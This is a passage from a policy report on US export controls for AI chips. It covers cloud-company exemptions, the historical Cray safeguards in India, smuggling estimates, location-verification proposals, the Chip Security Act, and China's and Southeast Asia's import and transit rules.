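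The ownership test in both versions applies only "once" the chip is in operation, so an independent server builder in Taiwan or Mexico could hold the chips on their way to the data centre. This is practical, since American cloud companies don't assemble all their own servers, but any controls on the chips in transit have to come from other rules.

The exemption seems to include Blackwell chips. The Senate bill bans sales of "restricted" chips to companies from countries of concern, but it defines them as a subset of the "covered" chips that the exemption applies to. So Microsoft wouldn't need a licence under either of the two requirements to send B200s to its own site in Malaysia, while BIS would have to refuse a sale to a Chinese-owned company nearby.

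The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee offered to the defence bill in June, repeats the Senate's exemption almost word for word. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) reports that the December bill takes language from the Overwatch Act, but this does not establish that the bill includes the exemption. The Senate's April text banned Blackwell sales to China with no end date, while press accounts of the final version describe a ban of at least 18 months, so negotiators have changed other important parts.

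If the exemption became law, BIS could no longer withdraw it by changing a regulation. This would give American cloud companies more confidence to build abroad, and host countries a reason to attract those companies instead of helping a local firm through the licensing process. The bill requires BIS only to "consider" a similar exemption for allies.

### The Cray in New Delhi

The United States has tried before to control powerful computers abroad. In the 1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. US officials feared the machine could also help India design nuclear weapons or missiles. They refused the two-processor Cray X-MP/24 that India preferred, and in 1987 approved the sale of the one-processor X-MP/14.

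The sale came with a safeguard plan. India had to use the computer for agreed purposes such as weather research, restrict who could work on it, and accept supervision by staff of the manufacturer, Cray Research. The Indian government owned the computer and kept it in India, but Cray's employees could observe on site how it was used, which is access that neither a headquarters rule nor an ordinary licence condition provides.

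In the 1990s, US regulations listed safeguards that officials could require for such exports, including round-the-clock guards, records of each user's work, regular inspections by the supplier and a ban on moving the computer without permission. The safeguard plans made the supplier partly responsible for enforcement. Cray had a strong reason to take that responsibility seriously because it needed licences for future sales.

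A similar arrangement would be affordable for a large AI data centre. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people once holidays are included. Four posts would need 20 people, who might cost $6 million a year at $300,000 each. If a site held 35,000 chips worth $40,000 each, the annual staffing cost would be about 0.4% of the chips' value. Four posts would be far too expensive for a site with 100 chips.

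Supplier staff could count the machines and notice if someone removed a rack, but they would find it much harder to review what the machines were running. The Cray in New Delhi had a limited group of users and a known purpose, while an AI cloud may run programs for thousands of customers who expect privacy. An observer who could read those programs might also learn the host country's commercial and government secrets.

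The safeguards became less useful as ordinary computers improved. US officials repeatedly raised the performance level at which the strict rules applied, and in 1996 they replaced the supercomputer regime with rules that sorted countries into four tiers. By then, buyers could connect many common processors to get performance that had once required a Cray. India's own PARAM 8000, completed in 1991, worked this way.

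Many Indians remember the PARAM supercomputer as India's response to American restrictions. The restrictions gave the project political support, but India might have built a supercomputer anyway, and it kept buying foreign ones. AI chips are harder to replace with ordinary processors than a Cray was, because the fastest ones depend on advanced factories and memory that few companies can supply. American supervision of AI chips might therefore remain effective for longer.

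### Security for the supplier, dependence for the host

Supporters of American control can point to how quickly an American operator could act. If a court or the Commerce Department ordered Microsoft to close a customer's account in Abu Dhabi, the company's engineers could do so within hours. G42 might comply with a request just as fast, but it would first have to consider what the Emirati government wanted. An American company also has assets, managers and records in the United States that investigators can reach if it lies.

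The speed of a cutoff also worries the host country. Tom's Hardware interprets the Overwatch exemption as a way to export AI "as a service" while ownership and leverage stay permanently with the United States. A hospital or ministry that relied on such a service could lose it over a dispute unrelated to chips. Any buyer of American chips depends on the United States for replacements, but a country that owns its chips can usually keep them running for several years, whereas one that only hosts them may have to stop using them the same day.

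In a commentary, Fudan University in Shanghai criticises one such arrangement, a US system in which projects with more than 1,000 chips would probably need American approval before anyone could seek an export licence. Fudan calls the review "largely one-way", because applicants would disclose sensitive details of their data centres and get no comparable information in return. A Chinese university has an obvious interest in discouraging American controls, but an Indian or Brazilian company could reasonably make the same complaint.

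Host countries may respond by looking for other suppliers. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warned that the diffusion rule's limits would push countries towards open-source AI and a separate, China-led set of technologies. It listed Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and Singapore among the economies that stood to lose. Since BIS never enforced the limits, nobody can tell how many countries would have switched. The warning is most persuasive for countries that can get enough Chinese chips, but China's own companies want those chips too.

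American ownership also gives the host country some power over the supplier. Suppose an American company has 50,000 of its 100,000 chips in one country and the government there seizes them. The company loses half its computing power, and the host gets chips that may work for years without new software. The United States could retaliate, but it would have much to lose from a long dispute. Under the diffusion rule's 7% limit, the company could have had at most 7,000 chips there. Removing that limit gave American companies more freedom to build in places like the Gulf, but it also left them more exposed to the governments there.

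A host country with bargaining power can negotiate more than one kind of arrangement. The UAE sought chips for G42 as well as data centres for American companies, so it would not lose everything if one American operator withdrew. Poorer countries could ask for smaller protections, such as a notice period before a shutdown or an option to buy the chips if the operator leaves. Either would reduce their dependence, but a notice period would also give a dishonest customer time to finish its work, and buying the chips would require a new American licence.

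## Checking that delivered chips stay where they should

A government can use its power over an owner, operator or licence only if it finds out that the chips have moved. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips without anyone noticing in time, and much of the current debate in Washington is about how to detect smuggling sooner.

### What the smuggling cases establish

On 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced that China could buy the H200, US prosecutors unsealed a case about illegal shipments of the chip to China. Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI computing, counts 1,776 of the chips as having reached China, based on the plea deal.

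The larger cases rest on weaker evidence so far:

| Case | Reported scale | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hao Global | $160 million of chips, including attempts | Guilty plea |
| Three men affiliated with Super Micro, an American server maker | $2.5 billion of servers, of which at least $510 million allegedly reached China | Indictment in 2026 |
| Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Press investigation and a federal indictment; the company denies wrongdoing |

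According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found equipment equal to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The gap does not prove smuggling, since some of the chips could have been in storage or on their way to another site, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none went to China. The Business Times reports that a federal indictment now alleges Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China.

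*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, identifies three pathways by which restricted chips "likely" reach Chinese users, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. It draws on Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers.

Nvidia's position on whether its chips are being smuggled has changed. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's large systems weighs nearly two tonnes, according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he still maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. His testimony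 largely settles whether smuggling happens, though it is not a legal finding about any customer.

### How many chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. Many of the smuggled chips were faster than an H100, so the central estimate corresponds to about 466,000 actual chips.

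The estimate combines two calculations. The first starts with the chips reported in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of grey-market sellers in China by the amount each one sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

The detection rate causes most of the uncertainty about the total number of smuggled chips. If investigators have found a quarter of them, every 100,000 known chips imply a total of 400,000. If they have found 80%, the total is only 125,000, and if they have found 10%, it is a million. Epoch AI uses a median of about 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, which is reasonable but hard to test.

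Other estimates are similar. CNAS put the number for 2024 alone at about 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 and 2025 together. These estimates are not independent, because the ChinaTalk estimate builds on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method.

An H200 has the same processing speed as an H100, so Epoch AI's central figure is about 33 times the roughly 20,000 H200s that had reportedly reached China under licence by August 2026. Even the low end of the range is more than 14 times that number. The January rule's conditions apply only to the licensed trade, which has so far been much smaller than the unlicensed trade.

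### Inventories and company statements

The simplest check is to compare records. An auditor picks chips at random and traces them through invoices, air waybills and warehouse receipts to the data centre that should have them. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate this method's effectiveness as low because companies can forge documents and use other companies to hide their involvement. They think it would work mainly against unsophisticated smugglers.

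Records are often poor even when nobody is cheating. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* notes that Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue in financial year 2025 to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% there. Customers used Singapore to centralise invoicing, so the sales figures did not show where the chips went. BIS has the quantities and buyers from licence applications and export filings, but these cover past shipments rather than current stock. Its general record-keeping rules do not require buyers to keep inventory logs. Only data centres with validated end user status must keep them, and they report to BIS twice a year.

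Another option is company attestation, in which the owner signs a statement that the chips are still at the approved address. This costs almost nothing but is the easiest check to evade, since a company willing to smuggle chips will also be willing to sign a false statement. Its value is mostly legal. A false statement gives prosecutors something definite to charge, whereas at present Nvidia and the server makers are generally not responsible for what a reseller does unless they know about it. "Knowing" covers more than actual awareness, because BIS expects exporters to investigate warning signs and forbids them to avoid finding out.

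### Inspections

Inspectors who visit a data centre can check the serial numbers on a random sample of chips against a list. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection as highly effective but expensive, and recommend it for risky exports rather than routinely. Inspectors also need a good inventory, because they can't tell what is missing unless they know what should be there. Even without one, they might notice that a building is far too small for the number of chips a company has bought.

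Inspectors can still be deceived during a visit. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the conspirators replaced servers that had already gone to China with non-working replicas bearing manufacturers' labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check people's credentials against a list sent in advance, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment runs. A chip that is switched on can prove its identity with a secret cryptographic key, which is much harder to copy than a label.

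Video inspection is cheaper. Inspectors can watch through fixed cameras or direct an employee who carries a camera through the building. But AI can now generate a convincing live video of a server room. Inspectors can make such fakery harder by giving instructions the company could not have predicted, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Avellar and Grunewald rate both kinds of video inspection as medium.

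They also propose that BIS pick chips at random and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip that is secretly in Shenzhen would be hard to deliver to Kuala Lumpur in that time. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace failed chips. At one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 such chips, staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. By the same arithmetic as in the laboratory test, if 50,000 of a company's 136,000 chips were missing, ten random requests would have about a 99% chance of including at least one missing chip. BIS would need a registry of chips to choose from, and embassy staff who could recognise a fake.

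All these checks start from a declared location. This approach failed in Iraq, where the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on declared sites and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Similarly, inspectors could check a data centre in Johor perfectly and still learn nothing about chips that a distributor never declared.

### Timing a reply from the chip

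The most discussed alternative to a visit is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. This method uses ordinary network connections and trusted computers at known locations, called landmark servers. Satellite positioning is a poor choice because the signals are easy to fake and often can't get through a data centre's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

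A landmark server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

Let t be that time, d the distance to the chip and c the speed of light. The signal has to cover the distance twice, and nothing travels faster than light, so 2d cannot be more than c × t. Dividing by two gives the limit:

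d ≤ c × t / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip can be at most 150 km away for each millisecond a signal takes to reach it and return. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 17 milliseconds, the chip is at most 17 × 150 = 2,550 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

| Reply to Singapore | Greatest possible distance | A place this rules out |
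|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | Kuala Lumpur |
| 5 ms | 750 km | Jakarta |
| 17 ms | 2,550 km | Shenzhen |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | Neither Shenzhen nor Shanghai |

A chip that really is in a Johor data centre should pass easily, since it is close enough to Singapore to reply within a few milliseconds. A chip in Shenzhen would struggle to get near the limit, because signals in glass fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light and the round trip would take about 26 milliseconds even through a perfectly straight cable. The limit has to suit the geography, though. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is only about 2,000 km from Singapore, so ruling it out requires a reply within about 13 milliseconds.

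A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one may only mean that the network was congested or the message took a roundabout route. The owner can also delay the reply deliberately, which hides the chip's location but doesn't help it pass the test. A failed test is therefore only a reason to try again from another server or to send an inspector.

Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could use unusually fast private lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. This would work against a limit based on normal internet speeds, but not against one based on the speed of light. The test has two more serious weaknesses. It locates whatever device holds the secret key, so it fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, and it also fails if someone takes control of a landmark server.

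The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is good enough to distinguish Malaysia from China but not one data centre from its neighbour. Light travels 32 km and back in roughly 0.2 milliseconds, so even very small delays matter.

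Timing is therefore much better suited to chips in third countries than to H200s sold to China under the January rule. A server in Hong Kong could confirm that Tencent's chips were somewhere around Shenzhen, where they might be allowed to be, but it would not detect a transfer to a military research institute nearby. The test also doesn't reveal who is using a chip over a network, and it doesn't work while the chip is in a crate, a warehouse or a data centre deliberately kept offline.

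### What the checks would cost

A network of landmark servers would cost between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, according to the estimate that Avellar and Grunewald use, plus less than $1 million to develop the chips' control software. If the network covered a million chips, even the higher figure would be only $12.50 a year for each $30,000 chip. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, projected an even lower cost of less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and run it for several years.

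CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial". The main expense is probably investigating failed tests, rather than the servers. If 1% of a million chips failed a monthly test for innocent reasons, there would be 10,000 failures to explain every month, although many would share a building and a cause. BIS has few people to do this. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even that would not be enough. They would let private auditors accredited by BIS do much of the work, but that accreditation system does not exist yet.

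They rate the checks as follows:

| Check | Effectiveness | Access the owner must give |
|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | None beyond existing records |
| Video inspection | Medium | Limited or remote |
| On-site inspection | High | Full access to the building |
| Random return of chips | High | The chips themselves, for a short time |
| Timed reply | High | None to the building |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not the results of trials. CSET judged each method by its accuracy and security, and by whether regulators can verify the result and repeat the method. It concluded that timed replies and physical inspections are the most feasible, and that timing is the cheaper of the two as the number of chips grows. CSET ranks timing above returning chips by post, while Avellar and Grunewald rate the two equally.

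Both studies propose running timing checks continuously to produce leads, which inspectors would follow up. They differ more in tone. Avellar and Grunewald offer a guide to putting the checks into practice within about a year, while CSET warns that location verification has "significant shortcomings" that have had too little attention. CSET expects it to generate leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to stop smuggling.

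Proposals also differ on who should run the servers. Avellar and Grunewald assign the job to chipmakers such as Nvidia. CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET has the better argument, because Nvidia earns money from the customers whose violations the servers would expose. CSET also wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Otherwise, each seller could reasonably assume that the next one was keeping track.

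### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal illegal diversion to a country of concern. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the act unanimously in March 2026, and it is now part of the defence bill. The March text allows software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, such as periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, so the mechanism need not be in the chip. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists company attestations as an option.

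The Commerce Department would decide which of these to require, so the bill could lead to anything from a worldwide timing network to a yearly signed statement. This flexibility is close to what CSET recommends for the first stage, when companies would try out different methods before BIS settled on one. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, summarised the defence bill's three export control measures by saying that any chip leaving the country "should be tagged", but the March text does not go that far.

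The deadlines have become longer since lawmakers introduced the bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compares the two versions:

| Step | May 2025 text | March 2026 text | Latest date under the March text, if enacted in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips must have a basic mechanism | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | December 2027 |
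| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | December 2028 |
| Stronger mechanisms required | Compulsory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | December 2030 |

The Commerce Department could act before these deadlines. But a chip sold in 2027 might leave the country with no mechanism, and by 2030 most of today's chips will be near the end of their useful lives. The requirement applies when a company exports, reexports or transfers a chip, so it might not cover chips already abroad unless a company later reexports or transfers them.

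Rehman's other main criticism is that inspections need only be "periodic". If a company knows when inspectors are coming, it can bring chips back for the day or remove anything it wants to hide. Inspections should therefore be random or at very short notice, as some nuclear inspections are. Rehman admits having no legal background, but the point is sound, and the replicas in the Super Micro indictment illustrate how much people can prepare for a visit. "Periodic" does not rule out surprise inspections, so the Commerce Department could require them in its rules. It would be harder to get a foreign government to admit American inspectors without notice. Private auditors who already work in the country would have an easier time, and requiring companies to return a few chips by a short deadline would not involve a visit.

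The bill also lets the Commerce Department decide whether to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. Making this optional seems strange, since inspections and timed replies both depend on such a record.

Nvidia has objected to putting any "kill switch" or "backdoor" in its chips. Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, points to a clause that partly answers this objection. Under the clause, the bill requires no mechanism that would hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch or software that disables it outside a permitted area. The system would therefore detect a smuggled chip but leave it running. Stopping it would take a seizure, a prosecution or pressure on the owner, none of which is easy once the chip is in China.

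### Is the technology ready?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade group for American chipmakers, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, according to Newsroom America's summary of an interview by MIT Technology Review, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

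Even without Foster's account, "infeasible" is hard to defend. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a basic version of the timing system for Nvidia's H100, and that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. "Untested" is fairer, because the published evidence does not include a trial in which smugglers with money and engineers try to fool the network, and a prototype on cooperative chips is little guide to how the network would perform against them.

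Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's local customers or an intermediary with ties to China. The article also argues that tracking at scale would need infrastructure and international cooperation that do not exist. The first point is correct, but it is a reason to check customers as well as locations. The second is less convincing for timed replies, which need a few servers in friendly countries and the owner's network connection.

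### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neocloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are newer and mostly smaller cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Nvidia describes the software as a secure tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It also said it would continue its own checks at customers' sites after delivery.

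The software began as a management tool. In May, Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reported that Nvidia was offering it free to monitor the health and integrity of large groups of chips. Earlier in November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers there would have to join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. The new requirement extends to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

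Nvidia says the software covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Voltgrid News points out that the announcement includes no starting date, list of chip models or penalty for companies that refuse. It also reports, citing Tech Times, that the software relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. If so, the software does not cover the H200, which is a Hopper chip.

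A smuggler would not install the software on a diverted chip, so the useful signal is a chip that Nvidia sold to a neocloud but that never sends a report. Nvidia would have to find such chips by comparing the reports with its sales records, including sales through server makers and distributors, and then tell BIS about any missing chips. The announcement mentions audits but does not commit the company to reporting missing chips on its own initiative. The Chip Security Act's reporting rule would require this if the Commerce Department accepted Fleet Intelligence as a security mechanism.

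## When the importing country has its own rules

A BIS licence allows a seller to export an H200 to China, but the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to import it, which was much harder to get in 2026. By May, the US government had approved about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. By November, Chinese officials seem to have let in only tens of thousands of H200s.

### How Beijing stops a chip that Washington has cleared

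China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), must approve each purchase case by case, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which draws on a Financial Times report from August 2026. BIS also describes its own reviews as case by case, but it considers whether the chips could reach a military user, while the NDRC apparently considers whether the company could do the work with Chinese chips.

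In July, The Information reported that officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models. Officials wanted the companies to prioritize Chinese processors for inference, the work of running a finished model. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, according to the summary of that report in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). That is less than a quarter of what the United States had approved. Treating training and inference differently makes technical sense, because training a large model takes thousands of chips that exchange data quickly, while a company can divide inference among small groups of slower chips.

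Beijing does not appear to have published any criteria, quota or deadline for these approvals. A company that gets no answer has no rule to cite, and officials can loosen or tighten the policy without announcing a change.

Customs officers enforce the policy at the border. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that China had sent teams to major ports to check semiconductor shipments for Nvidia chips. In mid-January 2026, within days of the new BIS rule, Reuters reported that customs officials had told agents H200s were not allowed in. A certificate from an American laboratory did not exempt the chips from this instruction.

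On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over possible "backdoors", or hidden functions, in its H20 chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted advanced chips to have tracking features, and it cited unnamed American experts who thought Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

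China's security concern is hard to separate from its wish to favour Chinese suppliers. But the concern has some basis, because the Chip Security Act could lead to exported chips with firmware that reports their location. The bill doesn't require a kill switch, but a Chinese official would have to trust Nvidia not to add one and future Congresses not to require one. A measure meant to make exports safer for the United States could therefore make China less willing to accept them. Nvidia could let a Chinese laboratory examine its firmware, but that might require an American export licence.

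### The H200 in 2026

Deliveries began in the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress on 14 July that "very few" H200s had gone to mainland China or Hong Kong, and called the quantity "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

| Date in 2026 | Reported position |
|---|---|
| May | BIS has cleared about 10 Chinese firms to buy H200s, but none has received any |
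| 14 July | Shipments have begun, in very small numbers |
| August | ByteDance and Tencent have about 10,000 chips each; Nvidia holds about 500,000 |
| Early November | Several internet companies have about 10,000 each; about 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong |
| 17 November | Nvidia says it is no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China |

These figures do not fit together well. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that when Nvidia announced the halt, it disclosed sales of $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which is enough for the reported deliveries to several companies but far short of the 600,000 that two unnamed people told Reuters were in Hong Kong. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the Hong Kong stock must also have arrived within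 about 16 weeks, at more than 37,000 chips a week.

One possible explanation is that Nvidia or its distributors still own most of the stock and have not yet recorded a sale. This would fit the August report that Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers. Reuters' sources may also have overestimated the number of chips, or some of them may have reached Hong Kong outside the licensed route. US officials could probably settle the question from customs records, but they do not appear to have published the totals.

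Colette Kress, who announced the halt as interim chief executive, gave no reason for it and did not say whether it was permanent. Nvidia's sales forecast included no licensed Hopper products for China. The halt still appeared to be in place in early December. Jensen Huang returned as chief executive on 23 November. His written testimony to the Senate Banking Committee ten days later, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), does not mention the H200 or any plan to resume sales.

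Beijing's refusal to let the chips in is the best-supported explanation for Nvidia's low H200 sales in China. Nvidia told its investors that Chinese restrictions had left it unable to sell all the H200s covered by its licences, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*. The company took a $0.4 billion charge related to the H200 in the first half of its financial year, and H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of its data centre revenue in the quarter that ended on 26 July.

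Chinese restrictions do not fully explain the timing, because Nvidia stopped just after its best quarter for these sales. The 600,000 chips waiting in Hong Kong may be reason enough, since Nvidia had little need to send more. Politics in Washington may also have contributed. Huang had resigned five days before the announcement over extramarital affairs, including one with the former head of Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of a diversion investigation. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* describes Nvidia's China sales as under heightened scrutiny as a result. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) presents the halt as Nvidia's choice to stop testing Washington's patience. That is possible, but Technopolis also reports that China was already refusing most deliveries, so Nvidia was giving up less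 than the headline suggests.

### Keeping the chips in Hong Kong

In August the Financial Times reported that Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of their American-licensed chips off the mainland, and were directing them to Hong Kong. The Reuters report in November is slightly different, describing the Hong Kong stock as waiting to enter the mainland. A company would build a data centre in Hong Kong if the chips were staying there, but would only rent a warehouse if they were waiting to move on. Without a published instruction, it is unclear which Beijing intends, and officials may not have decided.

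The arrangement works because US export law and Chinese customs law treat Hong Kong differently. Since December 2020 US export law has treated Hong Kong as part of China, so an H200 going there needs the same licence as one going to Shanghai. If Tencent later drove its chips from Hong Kong to Shenzhen, US law would probably not count this as a reexport, because the chips would stay in one country, or as an in-country transfer, because neither the user nor the use would change. Tencent would need new US permission only if its licence tied the chips to a particular site. China, however, runs Hong Kong as a separate customs territory, so the same journey is an import that mainland officials can stop.

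A Chinese company can still make good use of chips in Hong Kong. Shenzhen borders Hong Kong, so engineers there could work on a Hong Kong cluster with almost no delay. The main difficulty is that mainland law treats sending personal information to Hong Kong as a transfer abroad, with extra conditions. The chips would therefore be better suited to training on public text or serving foreign customers than to processing mainland users' records.

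Beijing gains a large reserve of computing power that it can admit in batches, while keeping most of the mainland market for Chinese suppliers. The arrangement adds little to US security, because the exporter does not have to describe the security of a warehouse that belongs to someone other than the ultimate consignee. Checking the chips' location by timing their replies would not help much either, because chips in crates cannot reply and Shenzhen is too close for the timing to differ much.

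The stock also tempts smugglers. AsiaOne reports that small quantities of H200s have moved through intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase is about $600,000, or $75,000 a chip, which is ten times the American duty on a chip with a customs value of $30,000. Growing demand for AI probably accounts for some of the increase, but Beijing's restrictions also contribute, because a buyer who could import at the licensed price would have no reason to pay the mainland price.

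### Could Hong Kong power them?

Based on a rough calculation, whether Hong Kong can power the chips seems to depend on how many companies build there. According to the headline of the August report in Tom's Hardware, it cannot.

An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts. The rest of the server needs power too. Nvidia lists its own eight-chip H200 system at a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts, and 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 such systems:

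12,500 × 10.2 kilowatts = 127.5 megawatts

Cooling and electrical losses might add 40% in Hong Kong's hot, humid climate, for a total of about 180 megawatts. The city's electricity demand peaks at around 10,000 megawatts.

| H200s | Servers alone | With cooling and losses | Share of Hong Kong's peak demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one company's reported maximum allowance) | 128 MW | 180 MW | About 2% |
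| 600,000 (the reported stock) | 765 MW | 1,070 MW | About 11% |
| 1,000,000 (ten companies with 100,000 each) | 1,275 MW | 1,790 MW | About 18% |

The first 100,000 chips would use about 1.6 terawatt-hours a year at full power, which Hong Kong's power companies could generate. That is 3.5% of the roughly 45 terawatt-hours the city consumes annually.

Finding a building with enough power would be harder. Hong Kong's data centres have a capacity of very roughly 600 to 700 megawatts, most of it already in use, and one company's chips would take about a fifth. Many older halls allow less than 10 kilowatts per rack, which is not enough for a single H200 server at full load. A company would probably need a new or rebuilt site, with its own substation, in one of the world's most expensive property markets.

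Hong Kong could accommodate one company's full allowance after a few years of construction, but it could not take the whole stock soon. An instruction to keep the chips there would leave most of them in storage. If an H200 has a working life of four years, each year in storage wastes a quarter of it.

### Malaysia, Singapore and Taiwan

Other governments have rules for chips that pass through or operate on their territory. These rules matter most for smuggling, because without them a distributor in Southeast Asia might be able to send a server on to China without breaking local law.

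In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or transiting high-performance AI chips of American origin needed a permit under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, effective immediately. The ministry relied on a part of the act that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list and requires a company to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance if it knows or reasonably suspects that someone will misuse the goods. At the time, the ministry was still considering whether to add the chips to the list.

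The permit requirement gives Malaysian customs officers a legal reason to stop a shipment, but it probably has two weaknesses. A trader may claim to have suspected nothing, which would be a better defence under a rule based on suspicion than under an ordinary list of controlled goods. It is also unclear whether "American origin" covers a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, although the ministry plainly meant to include Nvidia's chips. The requirement does not restrict chips that stay in Malaysia, whoever uses them.

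Since November 2026 the United States has also required a licence for many shipments to Malaysia, while the Malaysian permit covers chips leaving the country. The two governments could catch more diversion if they compared records. For example, they could check whether a company that had imported 5,000 chips was applying to export 3,000 of them a month later.

Singapore has relied more on ordinary criminal law. Its government has told parliament that it will not condone companies using their connection with Singapore to evade other countries' export controls, but it does not automatically enforce other countries' unilateral controls. In February 2025 prosecutors charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. The servers were worth about $390 million and went from Singapore to Malaysia.

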